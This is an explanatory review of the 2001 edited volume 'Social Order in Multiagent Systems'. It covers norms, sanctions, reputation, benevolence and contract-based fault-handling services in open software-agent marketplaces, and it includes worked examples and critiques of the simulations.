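# "Social Order in Multiagent Systems" (2001), edited by Rosaria Conte and Chrysanthos Dellarocas

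## What is the book, and what problem did its editors set?

*Social Order in Multiagent Systems*, edited by Rosaria Conte and Chrysanthos Dellarocas, is a collection of research papers about keeping order among computer programs that act for different owners and that nobody fully controls. Kluwer Academic Publishers released it on 31 August 2001 as the second volume in its series Multiagent Systems, Artificial Societies, and Simulated Organizations. It has ix + 239 pages, with an introduction and ten chapters in five parts. According to the publisher's description, the contributors all assume that norms and other social institutions are vital to such systems.

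### A marketplace of programs

In an online marketplace for music CDs, programs might do the buying and selling. One program looks for the cheapest copy for its owner, while another, written by a different company, sells a shop's stock and tries to keep the price up. Each is a software agent, a program that pursues goals and chooses its own actions without step-by-step instruction. Software agents that interact in a shared environment form a multi-agent system. This system is also open, meaning that independently built agents may enter and leave it, since any firm may connect a program or withdraw one. Nobody can therefore assume anything about the agents' inner workings or good faith. *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, a technical report from Imperial College London, includes among the marks of openness that the members' internal design is not public and that they need not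 share any notion of global utility, a common measure of how well the whole system is doing.

Such problems had already occurred in practice. In *Artificial social intelligence*, Conte (1999) describes BargainFinder, an early shopping agent that several CD stores banned because its aims may not have benefited any particular store. BargainFinder served its users but depended on the stores for access.

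The operator of a marketplace can build some rules into the software. If an auction closes at noon, the program refuses later bids, so no bidder can break the rule. The operator can't do the same with the rule that sellers describe their goods truthfully. That rule is a norm, a rule of conduct that a society imposes on its members but that they can break. In a 2005 review also titled *Social Order in Multiagent Systems*, Edmonds likens a norm to a sort of law, which may or may not have an official body behind it. He points out that norms are hard to program because people mostly learn them from experience, seldom write them down, and often leave them vague.

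A few more terms recur throughout the book. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a norm, such as a fine, a bad rating or exclusion from the market. An incentive is an extra benefit to the individual agent, supplied from outside to make it do what serves the group. An institution is a lasting arrangement of roles, rules and enforcement that agents can rely on, such as a payment service that holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive.

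Several contributors also draw on deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its basic operator, O, turns a statement p into "it is obligatory that p". An act is forbidden if its omission is obligatory, and permitted if its omission is not. Unlike "it is necessary that p", "it is obligatory that p" does not imply p, since the agent may fail to do it, so the logic can describe a society in which agents break rules. The book uses these formulas mainly as a shared notation, and Edmonds, who knows formal logic well, thinks that a reader can safely skip them.

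### The editors' three difficulties

The editors' introduction is titled "Social Order in Info Societies: An Old Challenge for Innovation". Its abstract groups electronic marketplaces with virtual enterprises, in which separate firms work together over a network, and systems that support military coalitions. It lists three difficulties that designers of open systems face in these fields.

1. Computers and networks are unreliable. In the marketplace, a payment message may get lost on the way, and the buyer's agent then looks like a defaulter although it did everything right.
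2. Independently developed agents come with incompatible assumptions and have limited trust in one another. One program may take "delivery in three days" to mean dispatch in three days. Another may have no intention of delivering at all.
3. The system as a whole can fail, and somebody or something has to detect this and respond. Pricing agents that each react sensibly to the last price they saw may, between them, drive the market into a spiral that none of their owners wanted.

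The marketplace illustrations, which are not the editors' own, show that the list covers more than dishonest agents. An agent may break a rule because of a fault, a misunderstanding or bad faith. A fine may deter a cheat, but fining an agent for a dropped connection doesn't restore the connection, and it punishes an honest agent for someone else's error. Anyone keeping order in an open system therefore has to find out what went wrong before deciding how to respond.

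### Rules laid down in advance and rules that emerge

When the book appeared, researchers had already developed two ways of giving a society of agents its rules. Yoav Shoham of Stanford University and Moshe Tennenholtz of the Technion in Haifa developed the first in a 1995 paper on off-line design. The designer sets "social laws" before the system runs, much as a state passes traffic laws before people drive. In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) turned to rules that nobody sets. They did so because the designer may not know what the society will be like, the society may change, and working out every rule beforehand might take too much computation.

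The 1997 paper defines its terms through game theory, where a game is a table of each player's payoff for every combination of choices. A social law restricts the actions available to the agents, and a convention is a social law that leaves them only one action. To decide whether agents have reason to accept a law, Shoham and Tennenholtz compare the original game g with g′, the smaller game left after the law removes the forbidden actions. The law is rational with respect to some value V if V(g) < V(g′). One candidate for V is the maximin value, the highest payoff an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do.

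Two small games show how the test works.

| Choices of the two agents | Coordination game | Cooperation game |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the first action | 1 each | 1 each |
| Both take the second action | 1 each | −2 each |
| One takes each | −1 each | −3 for the first action, 3 for the second |

The coordination game resembles choosing which side of the road to drive on. An agent on its own can guarantee itself no more than −1. A convention of driving on the left raises this to 1, as does a convention of driving on the right, so both conventions pass. The cooperation game is the prisoner's dilemma, with "cooperate" as the first action and "defect" as the second. An agent can guarantee itself −2 by defecting, and a convention of cooperating raises this to 1.

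The games differ once a convention is in place. A driver who switches to the wrong side goes from a payoff of 1 to −1, while an agent that defects when its partner cooperates goes from 1 to 3. Shoham and Tennenholtz can ignore the temptation to defect because they stipulate that a central authority imposes the law only if every agent accepts it, and then guarantees compliance. In a marketplace of independently built agents, nobody can guarantee compliance with a norm such as honest description.

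In Shoham and Tennenholtz's account, conventions emerge without anyone imposing them. Agents meet repeatedly at random and keep track of the rewards from their actions. Under the "highest cumulative reward" rule, an agent switches to whichever action has brought it the most reward in total. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that for a certain class of games this rule eventually brings the whole population to a rational convention. They also showed that no rule for choosing actions can do this arbitrarily fast. The argument resembles the coupon collector's problem, in which someone draws coupons at random until they have one of every kind, because random meetings take a long time to reach the last few agents. They used extensive computer simulations to measure how the speed depends on the agents' memory and on how often they update their choices.

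Those simulations used the coordination game, in which no agent gains by departing from the convention. Marketplaces face a harder case, in which agents can gain by cheating. The simulations are also limited because, although no one chooses the convention, someone chose the learning rule that every agent follows, which the word "emergence" tends to obscure. In an open system, the owner of a trading program can install a different rule. Advance design and emergence therefore both require some control over the agents, and the editors' problem arises when that control is missing.

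### What counts as social order

Cristiano Castelfranchi, Conte's colleague in Rome and her co-author on the book's second chapter, defined social order in "Engineering Social Order" (2000) as a pattern of interactions among interfering agents that allows some agent's interests to be satisfied. Agents interfere when the actions of one help or hinder the goals of another. The interests may be a shared goal, or something of value to all or most of the members.

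This definition requires little. A marketplace in which the sellers' programs quietly keep prices high has social order in Castelfranchi's sense, at the buyers' expense. The definition usefully covers orderly arrangements that nobody would call just or efficient. A proof or simulation showing that a mechanism produces order therefore does not establish whose interests the order serves.

According to the abstract of Castelfranchi's paper, computer scientists tend to rely on rigid formal rules, infrastructure that limits what agents can do, and security devices. Castelfranchi wanted to keep all of these but thought them insufficient. He expected decentralised control, which the agents exercise over one another, to be among the most effective approaches.

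Conte uses dependence to explain why self-interested trading programs would take part in such control, or care about it. One agent depends on another for a goal if it lacks an action or resource that the goal requires and the other has it. In a team, everyone depends on everyone else for the common task. In a market, a buyer needs only one seller, but every trader wants to remain a possible partner for future exchanges and depends on all the others for that, since they can shun it. This dependence gives reputation its force. Kasbah, an experimental marketplace at the MIT Media Lab, already had a reputation mechanism, called the Better Business Bureau. Conte stresses that because agents are autonomous and may not be benevolent, they need collective devices of this kind.

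The reasoning is plausible for traders that expect to stay, but weaker for an agent that can cheat once, leave, and return under another name, which an open system may well allow.

### The editors, the workshop and the chapters

Conte worked on social simulation at the Italian National Research Council in Rome. With Castelfranchi she had developed a cognitive theory of norms, in which a norm affects conduct through the agent's beliefs and goals. The agent has to recognise a prescription as such and then decide whether to adopt it. Their term "normative agent", which comes from this theory, means an agent that follows a norm because it is prescribed, whatever the payoff. Dellarocas, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought experience of electronic markets and a more practical concern with breakdowns. He and Mark Klein had tested services that handle faults in open multi-agent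 systems, and the unreliable networks and systemic failures mentioned in the introduction are closely related to that work.

The book grew out of a workshop. The bibliographic record of an earlier version of chapter 8, Egashira (2000), *The Formation of Common Norms on the Assumption of 'Fundamentally' Imperfect Information*, lists it as a paper from the Workshop on Norms and Institutions in Multi-Agent Systems, which accompanied the Autonomous Agents conference held in Barcelona on 3–7 June 2000 (*Agents 2000*, 2000). The record covers only one chapter, but it lists the workshop under the heading "Social Order in Multiagent Systems", later the book's title, and the Texas A&M University library catalogues the book as conference proceedings. The book was published more than a year after the workshop, so its chapters may differ from the papers presented there.

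The subjects range widely for a book on software. For example, Billari and Micheli (2001) write about demography in *Social norms on agents' demographic events*, which they subtitle as only "preliminaries" for an agent-based approach. In the table below, the questions for chapters 2, 4 and 8 are based on the chapters' abstracts, and the others only on the titles. The contents list doesn't name authors, and a dash means that other records don't either.

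| Part | Chapter | Authors | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1. Why Agents Comply with Norms and Why They Should | — | What reasons do agents have to comply? |
| I | 2. Are Incentives Good Enough to Achieve (Info) Social Order? | Conte and Castelfranchi | Do sanctions and other incentives secure compliance? |
| II | 3. Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm | Mohamed and Huhns | Can benevolence be a norm of an agent society? |
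| II | 4. Deliberate Normative Agents | Boella and Lesmo | How does an agent decide whether to obey when another agent watches and can punish? |
| III | 5. Contractual Agent Societies | Dellarocas | Can contracts provide the basis of an agent society? |
| III | 6. An Organizational Semiotics Perspective for Norm-Based Agent Design | — | What can the study of signs in organisations add to the design of agents? |
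| IV | 7. Social Institutions, Norms, and Practices | Balzer and Tuomela | How are institutions, norms and social practices related? |
| IV | 8. The Formation of Common Norms on the Assumption of 'Fundamentally' Imperfect Information | Egashira | How do norms help agents handle information that they cannot check? |
| V | 9. Computational Ecosystems in Home Health Care | — | How might communities of programs support care at home? |
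| V | 10. Social Norms on Agents' Demographic Events | Billari and Micheli | How do social norms bear on demographic events? |

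## Are sanctions enough to make autonomous agents keep to norms?

Conte and Dellarocas open the book with a chapter titled "Why Agents Comply with Norms and Why They Should". The title raises two separate questions, since an agent may comply without good reason or fail to comply despite having one. The next three chapters each start from a different motive for compliance: respect for the norm itself (chapter 2), goodwill towards other agents (chapter 3), and the threat of punishment (chapter 4).

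### An obligation involves two agents

According to the abstract of chapter 4, Guido Boella and Leonardo Lesmo want agents that decide for themselves whether to respect a norm. Their key idea is that an obligation involves two agents, one that has to comply and another that watches and can punish the first. Before choosing, the first agent has to predict what the watcher will do.

The deontic formula "it is obligatory that p" doesn't specify who will notice if p doesn't happen. Boella and Lesmo include that agent in their model, so a sanction happens only if the agent carries it out. The agent may miss the violation or have too many other violations to deal with.

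Whether a fine deters lying depends on how likely the fine is. In the CD marketplace, a norm requires sellers to describe used discs as used. As an illustration, with figures that don't come from the chapter, honesty costs a seller's program 3 a round in lost revenue, and the fine for lying is 10. If p is the chance of a fine, lying costs 10p on average, so it is more profitable than honesty when 10p < 3, or p < 0.3.

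Now suppose the watcher can fine only 20 sellers a round and picks them at random from the liars. If there are n liars, and n is more than 20, each liar's chance of being fined is 20/n.

| Sellers who lie | Chance of a fine | Average cost of lying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 10.00 | Honesty |
| 40 | 0.50 | 5.00 | Honesty |
| 66 | 0.303 | 3.03 | Honesty |
| 67 | 0.299 | 2.99 | Lying |
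| 200 | 0.10 | 1.00 | Lying |

If 40 of a market's 200 sellers lie, each liar would save money by stopping, so the number of liars falls. If 80 lie, each honest seller would save money by lying too, so the number rises until all 200 lie. To get any of them to stop, the operator would then need a fine above 30 or a watcher that can punish more than 60 sellers a round, although 20 punishments a round are enough when nearly everyone is honest. The same fine and watcher can therefore sustain either full compliance or none, and an outage that stops the fines for a few rounds could move the market from full compliance to none.

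The example assumes that sellers know roughly how many others lie and that they care only about money. Conte and Castelfranchi object to building social order on such agents.

### Complying because the norm says so

In the abstract of chapter 2, Conte and Castelfranchi define incentives as external to the agent and include sanctions among them. They distinguish two ideas of what a norm is. An "incentive based rational decider" responds to a norm as an input that changes its payoffs and therefore its decision, while a normative agent responds to it as a prescription and performs the prescribed action from an intrinsic motive.

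Conte and Castelfranchi expect incentive-based and normative agents to behave differently when punishment is uncertain. Violations should spread quickly among incentive-based agents, making compliance decline fast or even collapse, while compliance among normative agents should oscillate or, at worst, decline gradually. The abstract reports no experiment that tested this.

The marketplace example makes the first half plausible, since payoff-driven sellers abandon honesty together once enough of them lie. The second half is harder to derive. A purely normative agent ignores the chance of punishment, so it has no reason to start lying when the watcher is overworked. If it complies less anyway, something else must have weakened, perhaps its belief that the norm is still in force.

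Conte and Castelfranchi's earlier work leaves room for such a change of belief. Saam and Harrer (1999), in *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies*, summarise the three ways in which the pair had proposed to build a norm into an agent:

- As a constraint, the norm removes actions from the agent's repertoire. The agent always complies, but the designer can express only prohibitions this way and can't add new ones while the system runs.
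- As a goal, the norm competes with everything else the agent wants, and the agent may drop it when something more urgent comes up.
- As an obligation, the norm has its own place in the agent's reasoning. The agent can still give it up, though at a higher cost than an ordinary goal, and it can acquire new normative beliefs while the system runs.

Only the obligation version comes close to the normative agent of chapter 2. In 1995, Conte and Castelfranchi suggested that agents that reason about norms would be more useful than agents that merely conform to them, but wrote that they were "far from being able to execute such a test".

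Part of the prediction also follows from the definitions, since an agent built to ignore payoffs will be steadier when payoffs change. It remains unclear why anyone would send such an agent into a market. In the example, its owner gives up 3 a round even when nobody is watching, while a competitor's program keeps the money.

### What rewards do to people

Conte and Castelfranchi also draw on psychology to argue that incentives affect "natural social agents" (people) less than a model of rational decision predicts, and can even harm social learning and compliance with norms. They cite research on the overjustification effect, in which people rewarded for something they already did willingly may come to see the reward as their reason for doing it, and lose interest when it stops. One of the cited studies looked for the effect in a token economy, where participants earn tokens for desired behaviour.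 If the effect carries over to norms, a trader who was honest on principle might, after a year of honesty bonuses, start to consider whether the bonus makes honesty worthwhile.

Psychologists had not settled this question in 2001. The chapter cites a forthcoming meta-analysis of the effect, which pools the results of many studies, and a forthcoming paper by the psychologist Mark Lepper that raises concerns about meta-analysis. The wider idea still has defenders. In Outlook Business' *Discounting Goodwill*, Samuel Bowles of the Santa Fe Institute argues that extensive incentives, such as a subsidy for people who contribute to a public good, may impede the learning of prosocial preferences. His argument gives Conte and Castelfranchi weaker support than their wording requires, because he says only that this may happen, and he is describing how preferences spread through a population, not how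 one person loses interest in a task.

In any case, the evidence is about people. A program that only compares payoffs has no intrinsic motive that a reward could displace, so a fine can't backfire on it in this way. The findings still matter for the people who own the programs and for designers who want to copy human motivation into software.

### Do norm-followers lose out to cheaters?

The worry about the honest seller's lost revenue had already come up in the Rome group's own simulations. In *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) asked who bears the burden of a norm when only some agents follow it, and whether reputation can shift that burden.

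Hales (2002) rebuilt the simulation in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*. Fifty agents move around a grid of 10 × 10 cells whose edges join up. The grid always holds 25 items of food, each worth 20 units of energy, because a new item appears whenever an agent eats one. An agent starts with 40 units, uses 1 for each move, and dies if it runs out. Eating takes time, and a neighbour may attack an agent while it eats. Both agents lose 4 units in an attack, and the stronger one gets the food. Each run lasts 2,000 cycles, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

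Agents differ in when they attack. "Blind" agents attack any neighbour that is eating. "Strategic" agents attack only if the neighbour is no stronger than they are. "Normative" agents add a finder-keeper rule. Each new item of food belongs to the agent nearest to it, and a normative agent won't attack an agent that is eating its own food.

When everyone follows the same strategy, normative populations do best. Castelfranchi and colleagues report an average final strength of 5,585 in normative populations, against 4,727 in strategic and 4,287 in blind ones. Normative populations also had the fewest attacks (3,018, against 4,634 and 9,235) and by far the least inequality.

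Cheaters did better than norm-followers in mixed populations, the reverse of the result in uniform ones. When half the agents were strategic, and so ignored the norm, they ended with 5,897 and the norm-followers with 2,634. Together with the figures for uniform populations, these results follow the order of payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents did best when they cheated among norm-followers, next best when everyone complied (5,585), worse when everyone cheated (4,727), and worst when they followed the norm among cheaters. The match is loose because the mixed figures describe a population split in half, not a lone defector, but it shows that the norm-followers' loss was not due to bad play.

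Castelfranchi and colleagues then gave the norm-followers a memory. A norm-follower that is attacked while eating its own food marks the attacker as a cheater and stops respecting that agent's property. In a further version, norm-followers also gossip by pooling their lists of cheaters with any neighbours they haven't marked. The table gives average final strength in the original experiments and in Hales's reconstruction.

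| Norm-followers' knowledge | Cheaters, original | Norm-followers, original | Cheaters, Hales | Norm-followers, Hales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,897 | 2,634 | 5,384 | 2,800 |
| Own experience only | 5,973 | 3,764 | 5,329 | 2,870 |
| Own experience and gossip | 4,968 | 4,734 | 4,317 | 3,880 |

With gossip, norm-followers in the original were nearly as strong as cheaters. The remaining difference of 234 is smaller than the spread between runs, about 300 for each group, so norm-followers probably came out ahead in some runs. Private memory helped less reliably. It added more than 1,100 to norm-followers' strength in the original but only 70 in the reconstruction, where agents act one at a time in random order instead of all at once. Gossip made a large difference in both. Castelfranchi and colleagues also found that without gossip, norm-followers never matched the cheaters, even in very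 crowded conditions.

The gain came from redistribution, with the norm-followers catching up by taking food from known cheaters. In the original, when gossip was added to private memory, the cheaters ended with 1,005 fewer units on average and the norm-followers with 970 more. Gossip did not make the society more peaceful. Private memory alone had reduced total attacks from 5,202 to 4,426, almost entirely because the norm-followers attacked less (1,284 times, down from 2,034). With gossip the total was 4,448, as the cheaters' attacks fell from 3,142 to 2,417 but the norm-followers' rose to 2,031.

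Saam and Harrer doubt that this counts as enforcing a norm. Nobody in the simulation prescribes the finder-keeper rule to the cheaters, so the cheaters can't violate it and nobody can properly sanction them. They argue that if anyone breaks the rule, it is the norm-followers who take a cheater's food. They also point out that the norm is built into the simulated agents as a constraint, so we can learn little from the experiment about chapter 2's normative agent, which is supposed to recognise a prescription and decide to act on it. When Saam and Harrer reran the basic model with different levels of initial inequality, the finder-keeper norm reduced inequality only in fairly equal societies. In most unequal ones, it increased inequality because it protected those who already had more.

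The agents also never change strategy, whereas in a real market an owner whose program earned half as much as the cheaters would probably replace it. The simulation can therefore show which agents a norm leaves worse off, but not whether compliance would collapse or decline gradually, which chapter 2 makes predictions about.

Gossip also has to be accurate. In the model, no agent lies and none can repair a bad reputation. Hales tested a cruder form of reputation, in which one agent's cheating discredits its whole group. When one group consisted of cheaters and the other of norm-followers, the norm-followers scored 4,559 and the cheaters 3,730. After Hales swapped a single agent between the groups, the norm-followers scored 3,993 and the cheaters 4,146. Both groups soon had bad reputations, so every agent behaved like a cheater towards all the others. A marketplace that relies on reputation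 would need to prevent such errors, which is partly a job for institutions.

### Help that nobody requests

Chapter 3 turns from agents that refrain from harm to agents that volunteer help. In *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, Mohamed and Huhns begin with the example of a mattress lying in the road. Every driver can steer around it and lose a little time. A driver who stops to drag it away loses more time but saves time for everyone behind. The equivalents in software are dull but useful jobs, such as clearing up a failed transaction or removing a lock that a crashed program left on a file.

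Earlier researchers had used "benevolent" for agents that accept every request for help, or for agents that share the same goals. Mohamed and Huhns replace both with a definition in four parts. An agent is benevolent if:

1. it helps others voluntarily, without a command;
2. it intends its help to benefit the society it belongs to;
3. it expects no immediate reward (an agent that does is "instrumental");
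4. it helps while pursuing a goal of its own, and the help neither prevents it from reaching that goal nor brings the goal closer.

Mohamed and Huhns needed a new definition because Castelfranchi had dismissed universally benevolent agents as "neither autonomous nor rational". Other critics argued in more detail that an agent that always tries to do what others request is not running its own affairs. Mohamed and Huhns answer that their benevolent agent acts without any request, and that society won't punish it for not helping. This works, but mainly because their agent differs from the obedient ones the critics had in mind. Their definition also weakens the word "norm" in the chapter's title. They say that benevolence becomes a societal norm once all or many members are willing to practise it, which describes a common habit more than a rule that anyone lays down.

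Castelfranchi, Maria Miceli and Conte called benevolent agents irrational because they thought such agents waste resources on others. Mohamed and Huhns reply that a benevolent agent never helps at the expense of its own goal. For example, a driver taking a heart-attack patient to hospital leaves the mattress in the road. They add that a society that does well benefits all its members, and that kindness may encourage more kindness. The argument about goals shows that helping needn't be self-destructive. The argument from shared benefit has a gap, because a driver who never stops enjoys the cleared road just as much as one who does. Unless helping spreads or someone rewards it, a purely self-interested agent has no reason to stop.

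### The road simulation

To see when benevolence is beneficial, Mohamed and Huhns simulated a road 32 units long in runs of 2,000 clock cycles. By default, a car enters with a probability of 25% in each cycle, and mattresses land at random places behind cars with a probability of 10%. Removing a mattress takes 10 cycles and avoiding it takes 5. Each car has a random time limit of between 32 and 96 cycles, and a benevolent car stops removing mattresses once it has no time to spare.

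Moving the mattress takes the helper 5 cycles longer than steering around it, and saves 5 cycles for every later car that would have met it. Society as a whole therefore loses no time if one such car follows, and saves time if more do. The helper gains nothing from clearing the road because it drives there only once.

Mohamed and Huhns varied one factor at a time and measured the average time that cars took to complete the road.

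- **Traffic.** Cars in all-benevolent populations were faster at every density, but the difference was small once the chance of a car entering rose above 80%. In heavy traffic cars wait for one another whether or not the road is clear.
- **Mattresses.** Benevolent populations were faster up to a mattress probability of 40%. Beyond that there was no difference of note, because a new mattress soon replaced the old one and the helpers ran out of spare time.
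- **Share of helpers.** Average times improved sharply once more than 20% of cars were benevolent, and changed little beyond 50%.

Mohamed and Huhns conclude that a society needs only about half its members to be benevolent, but this figure depends heavily on the settings. A car with the tightest time limit can never stop, so even an all-benevolent population contains many cars that don't help, and more generous limits might lower the share required. Each experiment held the other factors fixed, so it is also unclear whether half would still be enough with heavier traffic or more mattresses. They were still working on a statistical analysis of all the factors together. They don't report how much results varied between runs, and they attribute the unevenness of some curves to chance.

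A more serious problem is that the published results average over all cars. In a mixed population, helpers spend the extra 5 cycles and the others don't, so helpers may well arrive later than free riders even while the overall average improves. The same pattern appeared in the Rome simulations, where it was visible only because Castelfranchi and colleagues reported the two groups separately. Mohamed and Huhns's simulator recorded the percentage of cars that arrived late, but they published only average times. They do acknowledge that benevolence can be harmful when few members practise it.

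*Benevolent Agents*, an earlier paper by Mohamed and Huhns (1998), gives another reason for caution. Its simulated agents carried boxes across a grid to a drop zone. In one layout, agents that cleared obstructing boxes needed between 409 and 472 moves, while agents that went round them needed between 544 and 628. In a layout with 21 boxes and three agents, the agents that cleared boxes needed slightly more moves on average (about 245, against 219). With only three runs of each kind, the difference may be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. With so few agents, hardly any others later use the cleared path.

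Mohamed and Huhns say that benevolence may not suit systems whose members compete for the same thing, such as money or power, and that a program seeking the best deal on a contract will not help its competitors. They see more promise in a shared store of search results, to which programs would contribute what they find on the Web so that others needn't repeat the search. But even there, they suggest that programs that contribute more might get priority when they use the store. That priority would be an incentive in Conte and Castelfranchi's sense, and a program that contributed in order to get it would be hard to call benevolent.

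## Can institutions keep order when the agents cannot be trusted?

Respect for norms, goodwill and fear of punishment all depend on how an agent makes decisions, which the operator of an open marketplace can't inspect. In chapter 5, "Contractual Agent Societies", Dellarocas starts from contracts instead. *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies* (Dignum, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) summarises the idea, which comes from economists, sociologists and organisational theorists who analysed human organisations as sets of agreements that serve the different interests of self-interested individuals. In this view, social order emerges as the participants negotiate their rights and duties.

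Dignum and colleagues built a model on this idea, with two kinds of contract. An agent that joins the society signs a social contract, which states its role, the rules that apply, the period, the price or conditions, and the sanctions. Agents that deal with each other sign interaction contracts. In one example, a seller has two days to hand over a bicycle, after which the buyer has one day to pay €500.

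The contracts refer only to results that others can observe, since the society treats its members as black boxes. In the model's deontic logic, O<sub>a</sub>φ means that agent a is obliged to see to it that φ holds, and viol(a, φ) means that a is in violation of that obligation. A sanction is a further obligation, and fulfilling it removes the violation. For instance, if a late seller had to pay the buyer €20, the payment would restore the seller to good standing.

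Someone still has to detect failures, such as the bicycle that never arrived. In a companion paper to the chapter, *An Experimental Evaluation of Domain-Independent Fault Handling Services in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Dellarocas and Klein (2000) describe shared services that detect and repair failures, and test them on a common method of assigning tasks.

### The contract net and its failures

The contract net protocol, which Reid Smith and Randall Davis described in 1978, matches tasks with agents in four steps.

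1. An agent with a task to give away, the contractor, sends a request for bids to potential subcontractors. It usually finds them through a matchmaker, a directory of agents and the skills they claim to have.
2. Interested agents send bids, stating for example how long they would need.
3. The contractor picks a bid and notifies the winner.
4. The winner does the work, perhaps subcontracting parts of it, and returns the result.

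Dellarocas and Klein give three examples of what can go wrong, one for each of the difficulties in the editors' introduction. First, an agent may die, meaning its program or computer stops. Second, a fraudulent agent can win most of the system's work and deliver nothing if it claims every skill and promises to do any task almost instantly. The third problem, "resource poaching", can occur even when no agent is faulty. A batch of long but unimportant tasks occupies all the subcontractors, and urgent tasks that arrive later have to wait.

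The standard defence against an agent's death is a deadline. If the result doesn't arrive in time, the contractor sends out a new request. This works, but it can be very slow when subcontractors have subcontractors of their own.

Suppose a record label's program orders a box set from an assembler, which orders the booklet from a printer, which orders the text from a translator. (The example is not from the paper.) Each supplier needs ten days once it has what it ordered, so the translator promises delivery on day 10, the printer on day 20 and the assembler on day 30. The translator's program crashes on day 1. The printer notices on day 10 and hires another translator, but now can't finish until day 30. The assembler gives up on the printer on day 20 and hires a new one, although the first is still working. The label gives up on the assembler on day 30 and starts again, and the box set arrives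 on day 60.

Dellarocas and Klein call this "unzippering". A single death at the bottom of the chain has doubled the total time. The abandoned firms are still working on orders nobody wants, and the matchmaker still recommends the dead translator.

### Survivalists and citizens

One remedy is to build better defences into each agent, which Dellarocas and Klein call the "survivalist" approach. Even the original contract net had some. A contractor that received no bids could find out whether all the qualified agents were busy, in which case it should try again, or whether no agent had the skill.

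Dellarocas and Klein object that each developer would have to foresee every failure in every setting, and that changing the defences could require coordinated changes to programs by many different authors. A single agent also cannot handle some problems alone. An agent would need to know about tasks across the whole system to spot resource poaching. Other agents would have no reason to accept its authority if it tried to shut down a broken agent that was holding them up.

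Their alternative is the "citizen" approach, in which agents follow simple, optimistic rules and leave institutions to handle most failures, much as people rely on courts, the police and disaster relief. A citizen agent needs to do little more than answer "are you alive?" and obey an instruction to cancel a task or announce it again.

When an agent registers, it states which protocol it uses. A shared exception-handling service looks up that protocol's known failures and creates sentinels, programs that monitor the agents' messages and query the agents when necessary. If a sentinel finds a symptom, a diagnostic component looks for the cause and picks a remedy from a library. Dellarocas and Klein had collected more than 100 strategies, which they expected to work across lines of business because the strategies concern the protocol, not the goods traded.

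Three further services keep records:

- An identity authority certifies the agents' identities.
- A contract notary records which agent is doing which task for whom.
- A reputation server records how well agents have performed.

The identity authority matters most when a trader cheats, leaves and comes back under another name, because the reputation server can't recognise it without a stable identity. Dellarocas and Klein have both services keep records by type of agent. If all copies of a program count as one type, an honest owner's copy could suffer for what a dishonest owner's copy did, as in Hales's simulation of group reputation.

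### What happens when a subcontractor dies

In the box-set example, a sentinel that polled the translator would discover the crash within, say, a day. The service would tell the matchmaker to remove the translator from its list and tell the printer to request new bids. A replacement hired on day 2 would deliver on day 12, the printer would finish on day 22 and the assembler on day 32. The other firms would rely on the service rather than on deadlines, so they would not give up on firms that were still working.

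Suppose the assembler crashes on day 19, when the booklet is one day from completion. The printer has lost its customer, and a new assembler would normally order another booklet from scratch. To prevent this, the service creates a proxy, a temporary agent that registers with the matchmaker and waits for the new assembler's request. The proxy then offers the booklet with delivery in one day, which no other bidder can match.

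The proxy is useful only if the replacement needs the same parts as the agent that died. Dellarocas and Klein acknowledge this and suggest cancelling the leftover tasks when there is no standard way to divide a job or when results go out of date quickly.

### The experiment

Dellarocas and Klein compared the two approaches in a simulation with three top-level contractors and either 50 or 16 subcontractors. Each top-level task required a tree of agents four levels deep, in which every agent above the bottom level hired two others. Each contractor therefore needed 14 subcontractors below it. Fifty subcontractors were more than enough for all three trees, which needed 42 in total, but 16 were barely enough for one.

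Any subcontractor could do any task, but only one at a time, and contractors chose the bidder that promised the fastest work. Survivalists relied on deadlines, while citizens relied on the exception-handling service. Agents died at random, and a new agent with the same skills replaced each dead one.

Short tasks apparently took 1,000 cycles and long ones 10,000. The paper's list of settings swaps two of these figures, but its formula for lifespans makes long tasks ten times as long as short ones. The formula also implies that lifespans were spread evenly between 0 and 100,000 cycles. At that rate, a full tree of long tasks would lose about four subcontractors even if nothing delayed it. With short tasks, fewer than one subcontractor would die for every two trees.

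The table compares mean completion times with those in a system where no agent died.

| Tasks | Subcontractors | Survivalists | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | Clearly slower than citizens | Less than 1% above the failure-free time |
| Short | 16 | Faster than citizens, especially in two-level chains | Slower, but the gap closed in longer chains |
| Long | 50 or 16 | 600–700% of the failure-free time at worst | 160–216% at worst |

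The results for long tasks show how much damage unzippering does when several agents in one tree die. The survivalists' win surprised Dellarocas and Klein, who explain that a short task lasted only about twice as long as the interval between polls, so early detection saved little time. Early detection also made contractors announce their tasks again sooner, which increased the competition for the few subcontractors available. The slowest contract still took less time with citizens than with survivalists in all four settings, including this one.

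The comparison somewhat favors the shared service, because the survivalists did nothing until a deadline passed. A contractor could poll its own subcontractors, but the experiment included no agents that did. Some of the citizens' advantage may therefore come from polling itself rather than from sharing the service. A contractor would find it harder to rescue orphaned work on its own, since it may not know whom its subcontractor has hired. Dellarocas and Klein had also predicted that the service would reduce wasted effort, but they report only completion times.

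The experiment's main limitation for the editors' problem is that none of the simulated agents was dishonest. It is good evidence that shared services can cope with agents that break down, but little evidence about agents that cheat. Polling reliably finds dead agents because they can't answer, but a fraudulent agent can answer "yes" to every poll and still do no work. The simulated contractors believed whatever speed a bidder promised, so they would have been easy to deceive. Dellarocas and Klein propose to track which agents repeatedly fail to deliver the agreed quality, cost or time and then to "kill" or "exile" them, but they didn't test this.

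### Who watches the monitors?

A marketplace with such a service no longer has to trust hundreds of traders, but it has to place great trust in the service, which can read messages, cancel tasks and shut agents down. Dellarocas and Klein argue that the service would have a widely accepted legitimacy that ordinary agents lack. Police forces and courts have such legitimacy where people accept the state behind them, but a firm joining a new marketplace may see the service only as a competitor's software that can shut down the firm's agents.

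The service can also mistake a live agent for a dead one. The simulated network never lost a message, so an agent that failed to reply was always dead. On a real network, a live agent's reply may go missing. The service might then remove the agent from the matchmaker's list and have the agent's customer hire a replacement. Requiring several missed replies would make this mistake rarer but slow the detection of dead agents.

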